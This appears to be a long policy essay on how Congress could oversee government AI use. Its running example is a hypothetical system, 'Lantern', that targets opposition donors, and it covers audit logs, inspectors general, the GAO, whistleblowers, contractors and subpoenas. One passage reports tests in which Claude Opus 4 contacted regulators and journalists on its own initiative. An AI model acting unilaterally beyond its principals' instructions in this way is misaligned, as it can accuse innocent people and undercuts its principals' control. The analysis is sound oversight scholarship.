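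The agency could give the auditor a doctored log. Hashes would prevent this if the committee received them before revealing its question, because the auditor could first check the log against them. Repeated questions can also leak secrets. If the committee asks how many people Lantern flagged in Ohio, and then how many it flagged there excluding one named man, the difference shows whether he was flagged. The software would have to limit such answers or make them less precise.

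A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. An agency could use one to prove that a log contains no query about any member of Congress. These proofs work well for simple counts and comparisons, but they still take a lot of computation for questions that require running a large AI model.

A committee could also send a few experts with security clearances to read everything and report only their conclusions, as the Government Accountability Office does in other fields. This needs no new technology, but legislators must then trust the experts.

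On December 3, White House officials met six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary accord on AI, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the auditors will monitor model safety, and committees of the companies' own boards will review compliance. These audits may not reveal misuse by the government, because an auditor could find a model safe even if an agency was using it to search for the president's opponents.

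### Access to the same models

Legislators could learn a lot by testing a system themselves. A staff member could give Lantern the records of two invented taxpayers, identical except that one donated to the governing party and the other to the opposition. If Lantern ranked them differently, she would have found a problem without reading any code. She would need to test the version the agency uses, including the agency's instructions, because the same model on a public website would behave differently. O'Keefe suggests that a congressional AI office provide a secure place for members to try prototypes, with cleared staff for classified prototypes.

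Forethought's coup report argues more broadly for access because if only the executive has the most capable AI, it can plan, draft and analyse faster than the people who are supposed to check it. The report recommends sharing strategic capabilities widely, including with representatives of every political party. It recommends restricting military and hacking capabilities to fewer people, with several government bodies overseeing them. Wider access could let a congressional office leak a dangerous model or use it against political rivals, so someone the legislators' party does not control should log their use too.

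The executive is currently far ahead of legislators in inspecting AI systems. By May, the Commerce Department's testing centre had agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safety guardrails, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

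On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government use their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government would also help choose which partners get early access. The order calls for appropriate limits on the government's use of the models but does not set them, and it gives Congress no access, reports or other role.

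Early access has a legitimate purpose, because a model that can find software flaws could help the government repair hospitals' and banks' systems before criminals get a similar tool. The order also says it creates no compulsory licensing. But agencies could have a powerful model for a month before almost anyone outside the developer had used it, and legislators would have no way to judge what it could do.

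Legislators could not read the White House's AI framework. The White House announced in August that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The Next Web points out that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, while the tests and thresholds are secret. Sources told reporters that it covers only closed models, which their developers do not release for others to download (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). In September it was still unclear who in the government has access to the models or reviews them, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

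Several groups have tried to get the framework released. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a government that sees these models first can also restrict the public's access to them, so it should publish its procedure. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit over the secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do this work where people can see and question it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On October 6 the framework was still unpublished, and two more Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

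In their August letter, Warner and four colleagues also argued that the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures" when it uses powers that Congress delegated, such as export controls, according to CyberScoop. This legal argument is strong where a statute grants the power, but weaker for a framework that companies join voluntarily. Perhaps for that reason, the senators also asked in the letter, which Senator Adam Schiff's office published, that the administration work with Congress on a public framework set out in law.

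Legislators have meanwhile lost a source of test results. Former officials told the Associated Press that the Commerce Department's centre has stopped publishing its research and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Supporters of the new arrangement say it could bring more influence and money to the centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year. The arrangement also supports O'Keefe's warning that Congress should not depend on an executive body for its knowledge of AI.

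Congress could pass a law giving its own security-cleared testers access to any model that agencies receive early, on the same day and with the same guardrails removed. Developers may be able to offer this access without a law, since the executive order does not forbid it, though the unpublished framework might. A developer could invite testers from both parties to its secure offices, which would spare Congress the cost of building a laboratory. Testing could reveal the model's capabilities, but Congress would still need the agencies' logs to learn how officials had used it.

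## Inspectors, auditors, whistleblowers and contractors as sources

A committee could test Lantern or read its log only if it knew the system existed. The reports and logs that might reveal it come from the Justice Department, and perhaps from the official who ordered the search of opposition donors. He could leave the order out of a report or enter a false purpose in the log, so legislators need to hear from people he does not control.

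| Source | Who chooses them | What they may see | How they reach legislators | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The president, with Senate consent, at large agencies; the agency head at many small ones | Nearly all the agency's records | Reports twice a year, urgent letters, testimony | The president, by dismissal; some department heads, by halting an inquiry |
| Government Accountability Office | The president, with Senate consent, after a commission of legislators suggests names | Most agency records, but few on intelligence | Directly, since it works for Congress | An agency that refuses records; the president, by certifying that they must stay closed |
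| Whistleblower | Nobody | Whatever the job involves | Directly, or through an inspector general if the matter is secret | An intelligence chief who withholds the complaint; a superior who retaliates |
| AI company or contractor | The agency that buys from it | Whatever the contract allows | Letters, interviews, testimony | The agency and the White House, by threatening the contract |

### Inspectors general

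Congress created inspectors general in 1978 to investigate waste and misconduct from inside the agencies. The president must choose them for their ability, without regard to party. An inspector can read almost any agency record and subpoena documents from the agency's contractors. The agency head supervises the inspector but usually cannot stop an audit.

Inspectors must keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. They write a report every six months, which the agency head must pass on to Congress. If an inspector reports an especially serious or flagrant problem, the agency head must forward that report within seven days and may add comments.

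In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's national security letters, which the bureau uses to demand phone, bank and internet records without a judge's approval. His staff read 77 case files and found that 17 contained possible violations the FBI had not reported. They also found that the bureau had obtained phone records with more than 700 letters in which it claimed an emergency, sometimes when there was none. The people whose records the FBI had taken did not know, so they could hardly have complained. An inspector could sample Lantern's searches in the same way.

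But the Attorney General may halt an inquiry that would require sensitive information about a current criminal investigation, though he must then explain why to Congress. Since Lantern exists to start criminal investigations, he could use this power to protect it, but legislators would at least learn from his explanation that something was wrong. A separate office, whose head answers to the Attorney General, handles complaints about how the department's lawyers use their power to prosecute. The inspector might therefore be able to examine the agents who used Lantern but not the prosecutors.

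On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". They included the inspectors general at the Pentagon and the State Department, but not the one at the Justice Department. The law requires the president to give both chambers of Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington held that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

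Trump's defenders argue that the Constitution lets a president remove officers of his own branch. They can also cite Ronald Reagan, who dismissed every inspector he inherited in 1981 and later rehired some. Reagan did not have to give Congress 30 days' notice, a requirement added in 2008. The notice gives legislators a month to ask what an inspector was investigating. After Reyes's ruling, a president who skips it has little reason to fear that a court will reinstate the inspector.

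The inspectors' offices still have their auditors and their legal right to records. Under a 2022 law, a temporary replacement for an inspector must normally come from the staff of an inspector's office, so a president cannot just appoint an aide. But the president can nominate an aide to the permanent post, and a friendly Senate can confirm the nominee. Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports the inspectors, and many of their websites went offline, including pages where people could report misconduct.

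### The Government Accountability Office

Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is harder for a president to control. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a reason listed in law. The GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as those from its chair, so the opposition can start an audit without winning a vote.

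Agencies must give the GAO the records it asks for. If one delays, the Comptroller General can send its head a formal demand and, after 20 days, report the refusal to the president and Congress. If the agency still hasn't provided the records 20 days after that report, he can sue. The GAO has sued for records once, in 2002, over Vice President Cheney's energy task force. A judge ruled that the Comptroller General lacked standing, and the GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed the right to sue in 2017.

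The president can prevent a lawsuit over records of activities that he designates as foreign intelligence. He or his budget director can also prevent one by certifying that releasing the records would substantially impair the government's operations. This second exception covers internal deliberations and law enforcement files, so it could cover Lantern's records. One of them would have to sign the certification, which goes to Congress as well as to the GAO.

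The GAO's access to the intelligence agencies is weaker still. The Justice Department has long maintained that Congress reserved this oversight for the two intelligence committees. In 2010 Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for the GAO's access. Under the rules he issued in 2011, agencies are to cooperate in general but withhold most information about core intelligence work. The GAO can therefore examine an intelligence agency's hiring and purchasing, but probably not whom its AI selects for surveillance.

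Where the GAO does have access, its audits have found things that agencies did not know about themselves. A 2021 report on facial recognition found that 13 of 14 agencies that used other organisations' systems did not track which ones their employees used. Officials at one agency told the auditors that its staff used no such systems, then polled the staff and learned of more than 1,000 searches. In 2023 the GAO checked the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found missing or wrong information in 15. Its survey of the Pentagon's AI projects found similar gaps. In 2025 the GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies, up from 32 a year before.

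These audits usually take months, and agencies may ignore the recommendations. They also mostly examine whether an agency manages its AI well, so an auditor might confirm that Lantern had an inventory entry and a training course without detecting misuse. Forethought wants Congress to increase the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security, but more staff would not be enough without wider access. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget almost in half, though the final law kept it level.

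### The path of an intelligence complaint

An employee who sees misconduct can tell Congress much sooner than an auditor can. If the misconduct involves secret intelligence work, the law sets out a route that protects the secrets and gives the employee's superiors a chance to respond. In the most famous case, an intelligence officer used this route on August 12, 2019, to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election.

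| Stage | Time allowed | What happened in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee or contractor sends an "urgent concern" to the intelligence community's inspector general | None | August 12 |
| The inspector decides whether it appears credible and sends it to the Director of National Intelligence | 14 days | August 26: Michael Atkinson found it credible and forwarded it |
| The director sends it to the intelligence committees, with any comments | 7 days | September 2 passed, and Joseph Maguire, the acting director, had not sent it |

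Maguire had asked the White House and the Justice Department for advice. On September 3 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the seven-day duty did not apply. It reasoned that the complaint was not an urgent concern because the president's diplomacy was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Dozens of inspectors general objected that this reading would discourage people from coming forward.

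Atkinson could not hand over the complaint himself, but on September 9 he told the committees that it existed. The House Intelligence Committee demanded it, newspapers pursued the story, and the committees received it on September 25. The House impeached Trump in December and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Two months later Trump dismissed Atkinson, saying he had lost confidence in him.

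The deadline therefore failed, and the complaint reached Congress because an independent official disclosed that someone was holding it back. The same legal argument could block complaints about AI. If a president's aides used an intelligence agency's model to profile his rivals, lawyers might call it White House business rather than an intelligence activity.

If the inspector does not find a complaint credible, the law still lets the employee contact the committees directly, but the employee must first ask the director for instructions on how to do so securely. In May 2025 an intelligence official filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director. The acting inspector general did not find the allegations against her credible. The official's lawyer later accused Gabbard's office of keeping the complaint from Congress by not issuing the instructions. Gabbard denied any wrongdoing and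 said she had learned only in December that she needed to issue them. Senior legislators saw a redacted version of the complaint in February 2026. A director should not be able to delay a complaint about herself for months, even if it is baseless.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Intelligence Committee sent to the floor in May, has a section on giving whistleblowers these security instructions in good time. Another section covers notice of criminal referrals, in which an agency asks prosecutors to investigate a current or former intelligence employee. If the committees received that notice, they could see whether agencies were answering complaints with criminal accusations. The bill also calls for reports on novel uses of AI and a review of how intelligence agencies use it to support targeting, and a whistleblower could tell the committees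 what those reports left out.

### Whistleblowers outside intelligence

If Lantern involved no classified intelligence, an agent who objected to it could skip this procedure. Since 1912, federal law has protected civil servants' right to give information to Congress. Tax records are an exception. An employee who believes that officials have abused taxpayers may show those records to Congress's tax committees, but not to the Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department. The agent could still tell the Judiciary Committee about the instruction to search donors, without including anyone's tax return.

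The agent's job would be less secure in practice than in law. Most civil servants who suffer retaliation complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent investigator, and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump dismissed the head of the office in February 2025 and a member of the board soon afterwards. The board then went about six months without enough members to decide appeals.

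People who work for AI companies may also witness misconduct. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people who tell their employer, federal officials or Congress about a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI, or about a failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone whose employer retaliated could complain to the Labor Department and eventually sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Employment contracts could not take these rights away. An engineer who helped to install Lantern would have a good claim to protection if she reasonably believed the search of donors was illegal.

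An existing law protects employees of federal contractors who tell a member of Congress about lawbreaking or abuse connected with a contract. It excludes work for the intelligence agencies, where separate and weaker rules apply. Grassley's bill would matter most to people whose evidence concerns the model itself, such as a hidden loyalty trained into it, because that evidence may not relate to any single contract.

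### When there is nobody to complain

All of these laws protect people, so they are of no use if an AI system did the work and nobody saw it. Exposure requires only one person to speak, so having many witnesses makes it much more likely. Suppose each employee who sees an abuse has a 2% chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 98% with 200 witnesses, 64% with 50, and about 10% with five. In reality, people influence each other, and an official who needs only five assistants can pick loyal ones, which lowers the chance further.

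AI also removes the objections that never become public. Many employees first ask a supervisor or a lawyer whether an order is legal, and some bad ideas are dropped at that point. If an official can type the order into Lantern instead, it can be carried out without anyone asking that question.

The Lawfare article asks whether having government AI report misconduct to Congress could replace some of what is lost. Models can already do something similar. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which it gave Claude Opus 4 access to email, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction to act boldly. The model sometimes wrote to regulators and journalists on its own initiative. In one test, it reported a plan to falsify the results of a drug trial. Anthropic warned that a model acting on incomplete or misleading information could accuse innocent people.

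The Ukraine complaint shows why that warning matters. Its author had not heard the president's call, but over four months he gathered accounts from more than half a dozen officials, compared them with public events, and judged that they formed a pattern. A model that sees one document at a time would lack that context. An official could mislead it with a false explanation, or an official's enemies could plant a forged document for it to find.

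The complaint also described how White House officials had moved the record of the call into a computer system meant for especially sensitive secrets. Software could have caught this without judging anyone's motives, by sending a notice whenever someone moves a record that way. For Lantern, it could send a notice whenever an instruction selects people by party, political donations or religion. The notice would include the exact instruction and the name of the official who gave it, and a human investigator would decide whether the instruction was improper.

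Congress would do better to require notices like these than to ask a model to decide when its government is behaving badly. Legislators could debate the list of triggers openly, and agencies would know in advance what Congress would hear about. The notices would miss misconduct that nobody had listed, and officials could avoid the listed words, for example by selecting people from postcodes where the opposition does well. Congress would still need human witnesses for such cases.

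The notices should go to the agency's inspector general and to committee staff from both parties. The inspector can interview the official and read related files, and the staff will know if the inspector is dismissed before finishing. Congress would have to require this by law, because a supplier that added such a feature on its own might give the Pentagon a reason to exclude it as a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic over its usage limits.

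AI could also help human whistleblowers. The Lawfare group suggests tools that would let them send information to inspectors or Congress anonymously and without leaving a trace. But a complete log of AI use would make whistleblowers easier to identify. If an agent asks Lantern who changed its instructions and then complains, her superiors can find her question in the log. A law that requires such logs should therefore forbid agencies from using them to identify people who make lawful complaints, and require agencies to record every search of the logs.

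### What AI companies can tell Congress

An AI company cannot give a committee the prompts and answers from its models if its contract forbids it to keep them. This limits how far suppliers can replace human witnesses when AI does the work. Forethought says that some contracts require zero data retention but does not name them. The terms probably vary, and a committee should ask for them before relying on what a supplier says it knows.

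A supplier that doesn't have the agency's prompts may still have other useful records. It usually knows which models it delivered and when, how much the agency used them, and what changes or help officials asked for. Lantern's supplier would know that it had replaced the model on day 30, and it might notice that the Justice Department's use had doubled. It would learn of the day 60 instruction only if an official asked its staff to help write it.

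Other contractors may know more. A software firm that connected the tax, travel and benefit databases would have the plans for Lantern, and its engineers might maintain the settings file that contained the instruction. The company that runs the servers might have access records. The senators who wrote to AI developers about surveillance in March might have learned more by also writing to these firms.

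The GAO can usually examine a contractor's records directly if the agency negotiated the contract instead of awarding it to the lowest sealed bidder. The Pentagon signed its 2025 deals with leading AI developers as "other transactions", a looser kind of agreement meant to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The GAO can examine records under such agreements only if they are worth more than $5 million, and a senior contracting official can waive this right after notifying Congress.

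### The November 2026 order

On November 20, 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. The order requires contractors and subcontractors to immediately tell the White House and the agency they work for about any "pending or future congressional request" concerning their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also obey instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential.

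The duty to notify applies even if Congress asks for nothing privileged, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). If a company disobeys, the agency must consider ending its contracts or barring it from new ones. These penalties are not automatic, according to Higham's *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (2026).

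The administration argues that agencies will hesitate to share sensitive information with contractors if they cannot be sure it will stay confidential, and that government programmes will suffer. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* quotes a further argument, that contractors may not know what interests the executive has in a document, so the government might have to go to court separately to defend those interests. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as a defence against "congressional overreach".

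Part of the order is reasonable. Executive privilege belongs to the president, and a company that hands over a confidential message could destroy his claim before he could make it. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that presidents of both parties have used the privilege against Congress. An order that told contractors to give the White House a few days to review messages from the president's advisers would be fairly easy to defend.

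This order goes much further. Its stated basis is procurement law and the president's constitutional authority. It covers far more than the Office of Legal Counsel's August 10 opinion, which had extended the privilege to some conversations with private advisers. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* lists the opinion's three conditions. The communication must relate to the president's official decisions, involve or reflect communications with him or his direct advisers, and be confidential. An email in which a Justice Department manager asks a supplier to adjust Lantern would probably fail the second condition. Yet the order lets the manager's own department decide whether the email is privileged, and sets no deadline for the decision.

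Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, called the order an attack on Congress's constitutional right to conduct oversight. Jamie Raskin, the expected chair of the Judiciary Committee, considers it "unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", according to Mayer Brown. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order was clearly unconstitutional. She added that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct, but does not protect a company from losing its contract for answering Congress.

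Lawsuits would probably dispute whether the procurement statute gives Trump this power, and whether the order violates Congress's right to issue subpoenas or contractors' right to free speech, according to National Law Review's *A Highwire Act*. Even if no court rules on the order, it does not cancel Congress's powers. A contractor that refuses a subpoena may be prosecuted for contempt, and one that obeys may lose its government work. Contempt prosecutions depend on the Justice Department, so for now most companies will probably fear the White House more than Congress.

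Much about the order remains unclear. It does not define a "request", so a phone call from a staff member might count. It does not mention the laws that protect contractors' employees when they report misconduct. Lawyers quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* are unsure whether it covers requests from the GAO. If it does, the White House would learn of an audit as soon as the auditors contacted a supplier. The budget office must issue guidance but has no deadline. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) adds that the order does not bind contractors until agencies inform them and require them to comply.

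The duty to notify probably harms a committee's misconduct investigation more than the power to withhold does. If staff asked Lantern's supplier about the day 30 update, the supplier would have to tell the Justice Department at once. The official who ordered the search of donors would then hear of Congress's interest before Congress knew anything about him, and he could delete the instruction, warn his colleagues and prepare an explanation. A committee that expects this should ask the department to preserve its records before contacting the supplier and, if it can, obtain a copy of the log's latest hash.

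The order's power to withhold covers only privileged communications, not every record of a contract. Committees could therefore start by asking for records that are hard to call privileged, such as bills, delivery dates, version numbers and the results of a company's own tests. They could also invite employees to come forward individually, since existing law protects employees and the order is directed at companies.

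Four days before signing the order, the White House had also tightened its control over officials. Its counsel, Will Scharf, told agencies to get approval from his office and the White House's legislative staff before any employee agrees to testify. Companies have continued to testify. Oracle executives appeared in the week of the order to answer questions about veterans' health records, and the company's co-founder Larry Ellison was due to follow on December 10. But the administration has little to hide from Congress about veterans' records, and a company asked about Lantern might receive very different instructions.

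## Forcing disclosure when the executive refuses

A committee chair who heard about Lantern from a whistleblower could write to the Justice Department and ask for the system's instructions, but no law would require the department to answer. Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia sent Trump a similar letter on October 28, 2026, after *TIME* reported that he had asked the Grok chatbot about Venezuela in December 2025, shortly before American forces seized its president. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they told him his prompts and the answers were presidential records and that he must preserve them. They also asked for details of logging and supplier contracts and a briefing by November 11. UNN's *Congress members demand that Trump preserve correspondence with artificial intelligence* quotes a White House official replying that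 the White House preserves all necessary records.

Raskin and Garcia could do little more while their party was in the minority. They expect to start chairing committees with subpoena power on January 3.

### From a letter to a contempt vote

Committees usually negotiate before they try to compel disclosure. A chair may offer to have staff read documents at the agency, or accept a summary in place of the original. Judges who later hear the dispute expect both sides to have tried to compromise. If negotiation fails, the committee issues a subpoena. Most House chairs can do this alone, while many Senate committees need a vote or the consent of the senior minority member. If an official defies the subpoena, the committee can vote to hold him in contempt and ask the full chamber to do the same. The chamber must then enforce its vote in one of three ways.

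| Route | Who decides | What the official risks | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | The U.S. attorney in Washington | One to twelve months in jail and a fine | The U.S. attorney works for the president |
| Civil suit | Federal judges | A court order, then penalties for disobeying it | Time |
| Inherent contempt, the chamber's own power to punish | The chamber | Detention, possibly fines | Neither chamber has detained anyone since the 1930s |

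The law requires the U.S. attorney to take a contempt case to a grand jury. Since 1984, however, the Justice Department has maintained that he need not charge an official who withholds information because the president claimed executive privilege. The Congressional Research Service expects the department to continue that practice. If the department refused to hand over Lantern's instructions, the Attorney General's own subordinates would decide whether to prosecute the refusal.

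The threat of prosecution is more serious once the presidency changes hands. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers, defied subpoenas from the House committee that investigated the 2021 attack on the Capitol. President Biden's Justice Department prosecuted both, and each spent four months in prison in 2024. Prosecutors have five years to bring a contempt charge, so an official who defies a subpoena in 2027 could be charged in 2029 under a new president, unless Trump pardons him first.

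In a civil suit, a judge decides whether the executive must disclose the information. A 1978 law lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas, but it excludes executive officials who refuse on the government's behalf. The House has no such law and relies on its constitutional powers. The Justice Department has argued that judges should not hear these disputes.

Congress can use its inherent contempt power without prosecutors or a judge. In 1934 the Senate sentenced William MacCracken, a Washington lawyer, to ten days in jail after his clients removed subpoenaed papers from his files, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so. That precedent would be useful against someone who deleted Lantern's log. But a sergeant at arms who tried to arrest a cabinet secretary would face the secretary's armed federal bodyguards. Some members would therefore prefer fines. In July 2024 the House voted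 210 to 204 against fining Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day for withholding recordings of an interview with Biden.

### Grounds for refusal

Executive privilege is strongest for the president's own communications with his close advisers and weaker for an agency's internal debates before a decision. Neither protection is absolute. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court made Nixon surrender tapes of his own conversations for a criminal trial, and courts may refuse to protect agency debates when they have reason to suspect misconduct. The day 60 instruction to Lantern was an order the system carried out, so it would be hard to describe as advice. Emails in which officials discussed whether to give the order would be easier to withhold.

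Since the 1970s the Justice Department has also claimed that the president's immediate advisers are immune from having to testify. An adviser with this immunity would not have to attend a hearing, even to refuse particular questions. Federal district judges rejected the claim in 2008 and 2019, but the department still makes it. Even if the claim is right, it does not protect documents or officials who work in the executive departments.

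The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. It comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which widows of men killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without showing it to the judge. When it became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained very little about the secret equipment on board. The privilege is a rule for courts, and members of Congress can read secrets that a plaintiff cannot. But it could still block a committee that had to sue, because the government might claim that the lawsuit would expose a secret system.

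Subpoenas for a president's personal papers have to meet a further test. In 2019 three House committees demanded Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) the Supreme Court told judges to weigh four considerations:

1. Whether the legislative purpose justifies involving the president and his papers, or whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere.
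2. Whether the subpoena is any broader than that purpose requires.
3. How much evidence Congress offers that it is considering legislation, and how detailed that evidence is.
4. How heavily the subpoena burdens the president.

The White House now cites *Mazars* to resist oversight in general. RedState's *White House Fires Back at Democrats' 'Lawyer Up' Threat* (2026) reports that White House counsel Will Scharf opened a November 9 letter to Garcia by citing *Mazars* and *Watkins v. United States* (1957), which condemned investigations conducted only to punish people. Scharf warned that abusive subpoenas might amount to "blatant criminality" (CBS News, *Top White House lawyer warns of "blatant criminality" in Democrats' investigations push*). Two days before the letter, Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate Democrats for threatening his allies, according to Bardella's *Trump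 World Threatens Prosecution. Democrats Answer With Preservation Orders* (2026), a partisan newsletter. By the end of the week, Attorney General Todd Blanche was softening his own warnings to the committee.

A prosecution would be very unlikely to succeed. The immunity that Senator Gravel relied on in 1971 also covers members when they issue subpoenas, and RedState, a conservative site, acknowledges that the Supreme Court has applied it even where the target alleged harassment. The letter may even help the committee. Common Dreams' *Trump Lawyers Mocked Over 'Pathetic' Effort to Intimidate Congressional Investigators* quotes *Politico*'s Kyle Cheney, who thinks Democrats can now tell a judge there was no point in long negotiations.

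Scharf is right that a committee needs a legislative purpose. When it subpoenas records on Lantern, the committee should name a bill that would regulate how agencies use AI to choose people for investigation, and request the system's instructions and change history over a fixed period. The department would struggle to call that excessive. Its objection would be stronger if the chair had demanded every document about AI and promised on television to jail the Attorney General.

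### Two long waits

The House Judiciary Committee waited 774 days for testimony it had subpoenaed from Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel. McGahn was a central witness in the special counsel's report on whether Trump had obstructed the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The committee subpoenaed him on April 22, 2019, but the White House claimed that he was immune and told him not to appear. The committee sued in August and won in the district court that November. A panel of the appeals court then held that the committee could not sue, the full court held that it could, and a panel found another reason to dismiss the case. The Biden administration settled the case before the full court could rule again, and McGahn testified in private on June 4, 2021, after Trump had left office.

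The other case began with Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents in Arizona let suspected smugglers buy guns, hoping to trace them to Mexican cartels. Agents lost track of many of the guns, and two were found where a border agent had been killed. In February 2011 the Justice Department wrongly told Senator Grassley that its agents had not let guns go, and it withdrew that statement ten months later. In October 2011 a House committee subpoenaed the department's documents to find out how the department had come to mislead Congress. President Obama claimed executive privilege in June 2012. The House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt by 255 votes to 67, his department declined to prosecute him, and the committee sued. A judge ordered the release of more documents in 2016, but the two sides did not settle until 2019, four years after Holder left office.

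AI developers replace their models faster than this. OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT in March 2023 and removed it at the end of April 2025, after 778 days, almost exactly as long as the committee waited for McGahn. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus after 22 months. A newer model can surpass a developer's best one within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and two successors before December. If Lantern's supplier updated its model every three months, a committee that waited 774 days would get its answer eight updates later. If a wait as long as the one for the Fast and Furious papers ended today, it would have begun in 2019, when OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2.

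An order to search only opposition donors would be just as damning after a two-year delay, but a committee that wants to test how Lantern ranked people needs the version that ranked them. Its first letter should therefore ask the supplier to store that version and its settings. A model is a set of files that costs little to store. In 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the models it releases publicly for as long as the company exists.

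Lantern's agents would keep opening investigations throughout the lawsuit, and the committee could not recover the time in which it might have stopped the search. A House subpoena also lapses when the two-year Congress ends. If the other party wins the next election, it may not renew the subpoena, so an official can avoid complying by delaying until then.

### Faster pressure

Legislators have had quicker results by withholding things that officials want from Congress. The defence act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of American strikes on suspected drug boats and some overdue reports. Hegseth let members of those committees watch the most disputed video the week Trump signed the act, though public anger may have influenced him more than the travel money did. Such a limit is easier to vote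 for than closing a programme because it inconveniences an official without endangering troops. But it has to become law, usually as part of a bill that the president wants to sign anyway.

Senators can use nominations to force disclosure without passing a new law. For nearly three years, Senator Wyden had tried to get the NSA to admit publicly that it bought records of Americans' internet use. In late 2023 he blocked the confirmation of its next director, and the agency cleared the information for release within weeks. A single senator has less leverage now, because in 2025 Republicans changed the Senate's rules so that it can confirm many civilian nominees in one vote. A Senate majority can still refuse to take up a nominee, but the president can respond by leaving acting officials in place, as Trump often has.

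AI companies also tend to respond faster than cabinet departments. On November 4 three Republican House chairs asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for a briefing about Chinese espionage and chip smuggling. On November 12 they gave him until the next evening to confirm an interview, "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). He appeared on December 1, which was 27 days after the first request, and two days later he answered senators' questions at a public hearing, as the Associated Press reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces chip export rules, had been on the witness list for that hearing. By late November he was no longer on it, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

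If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Senate can sue to enforce it under a 1978 law. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, and ten months after the subpoena a judge ordered Backpage's chief executive to comply.

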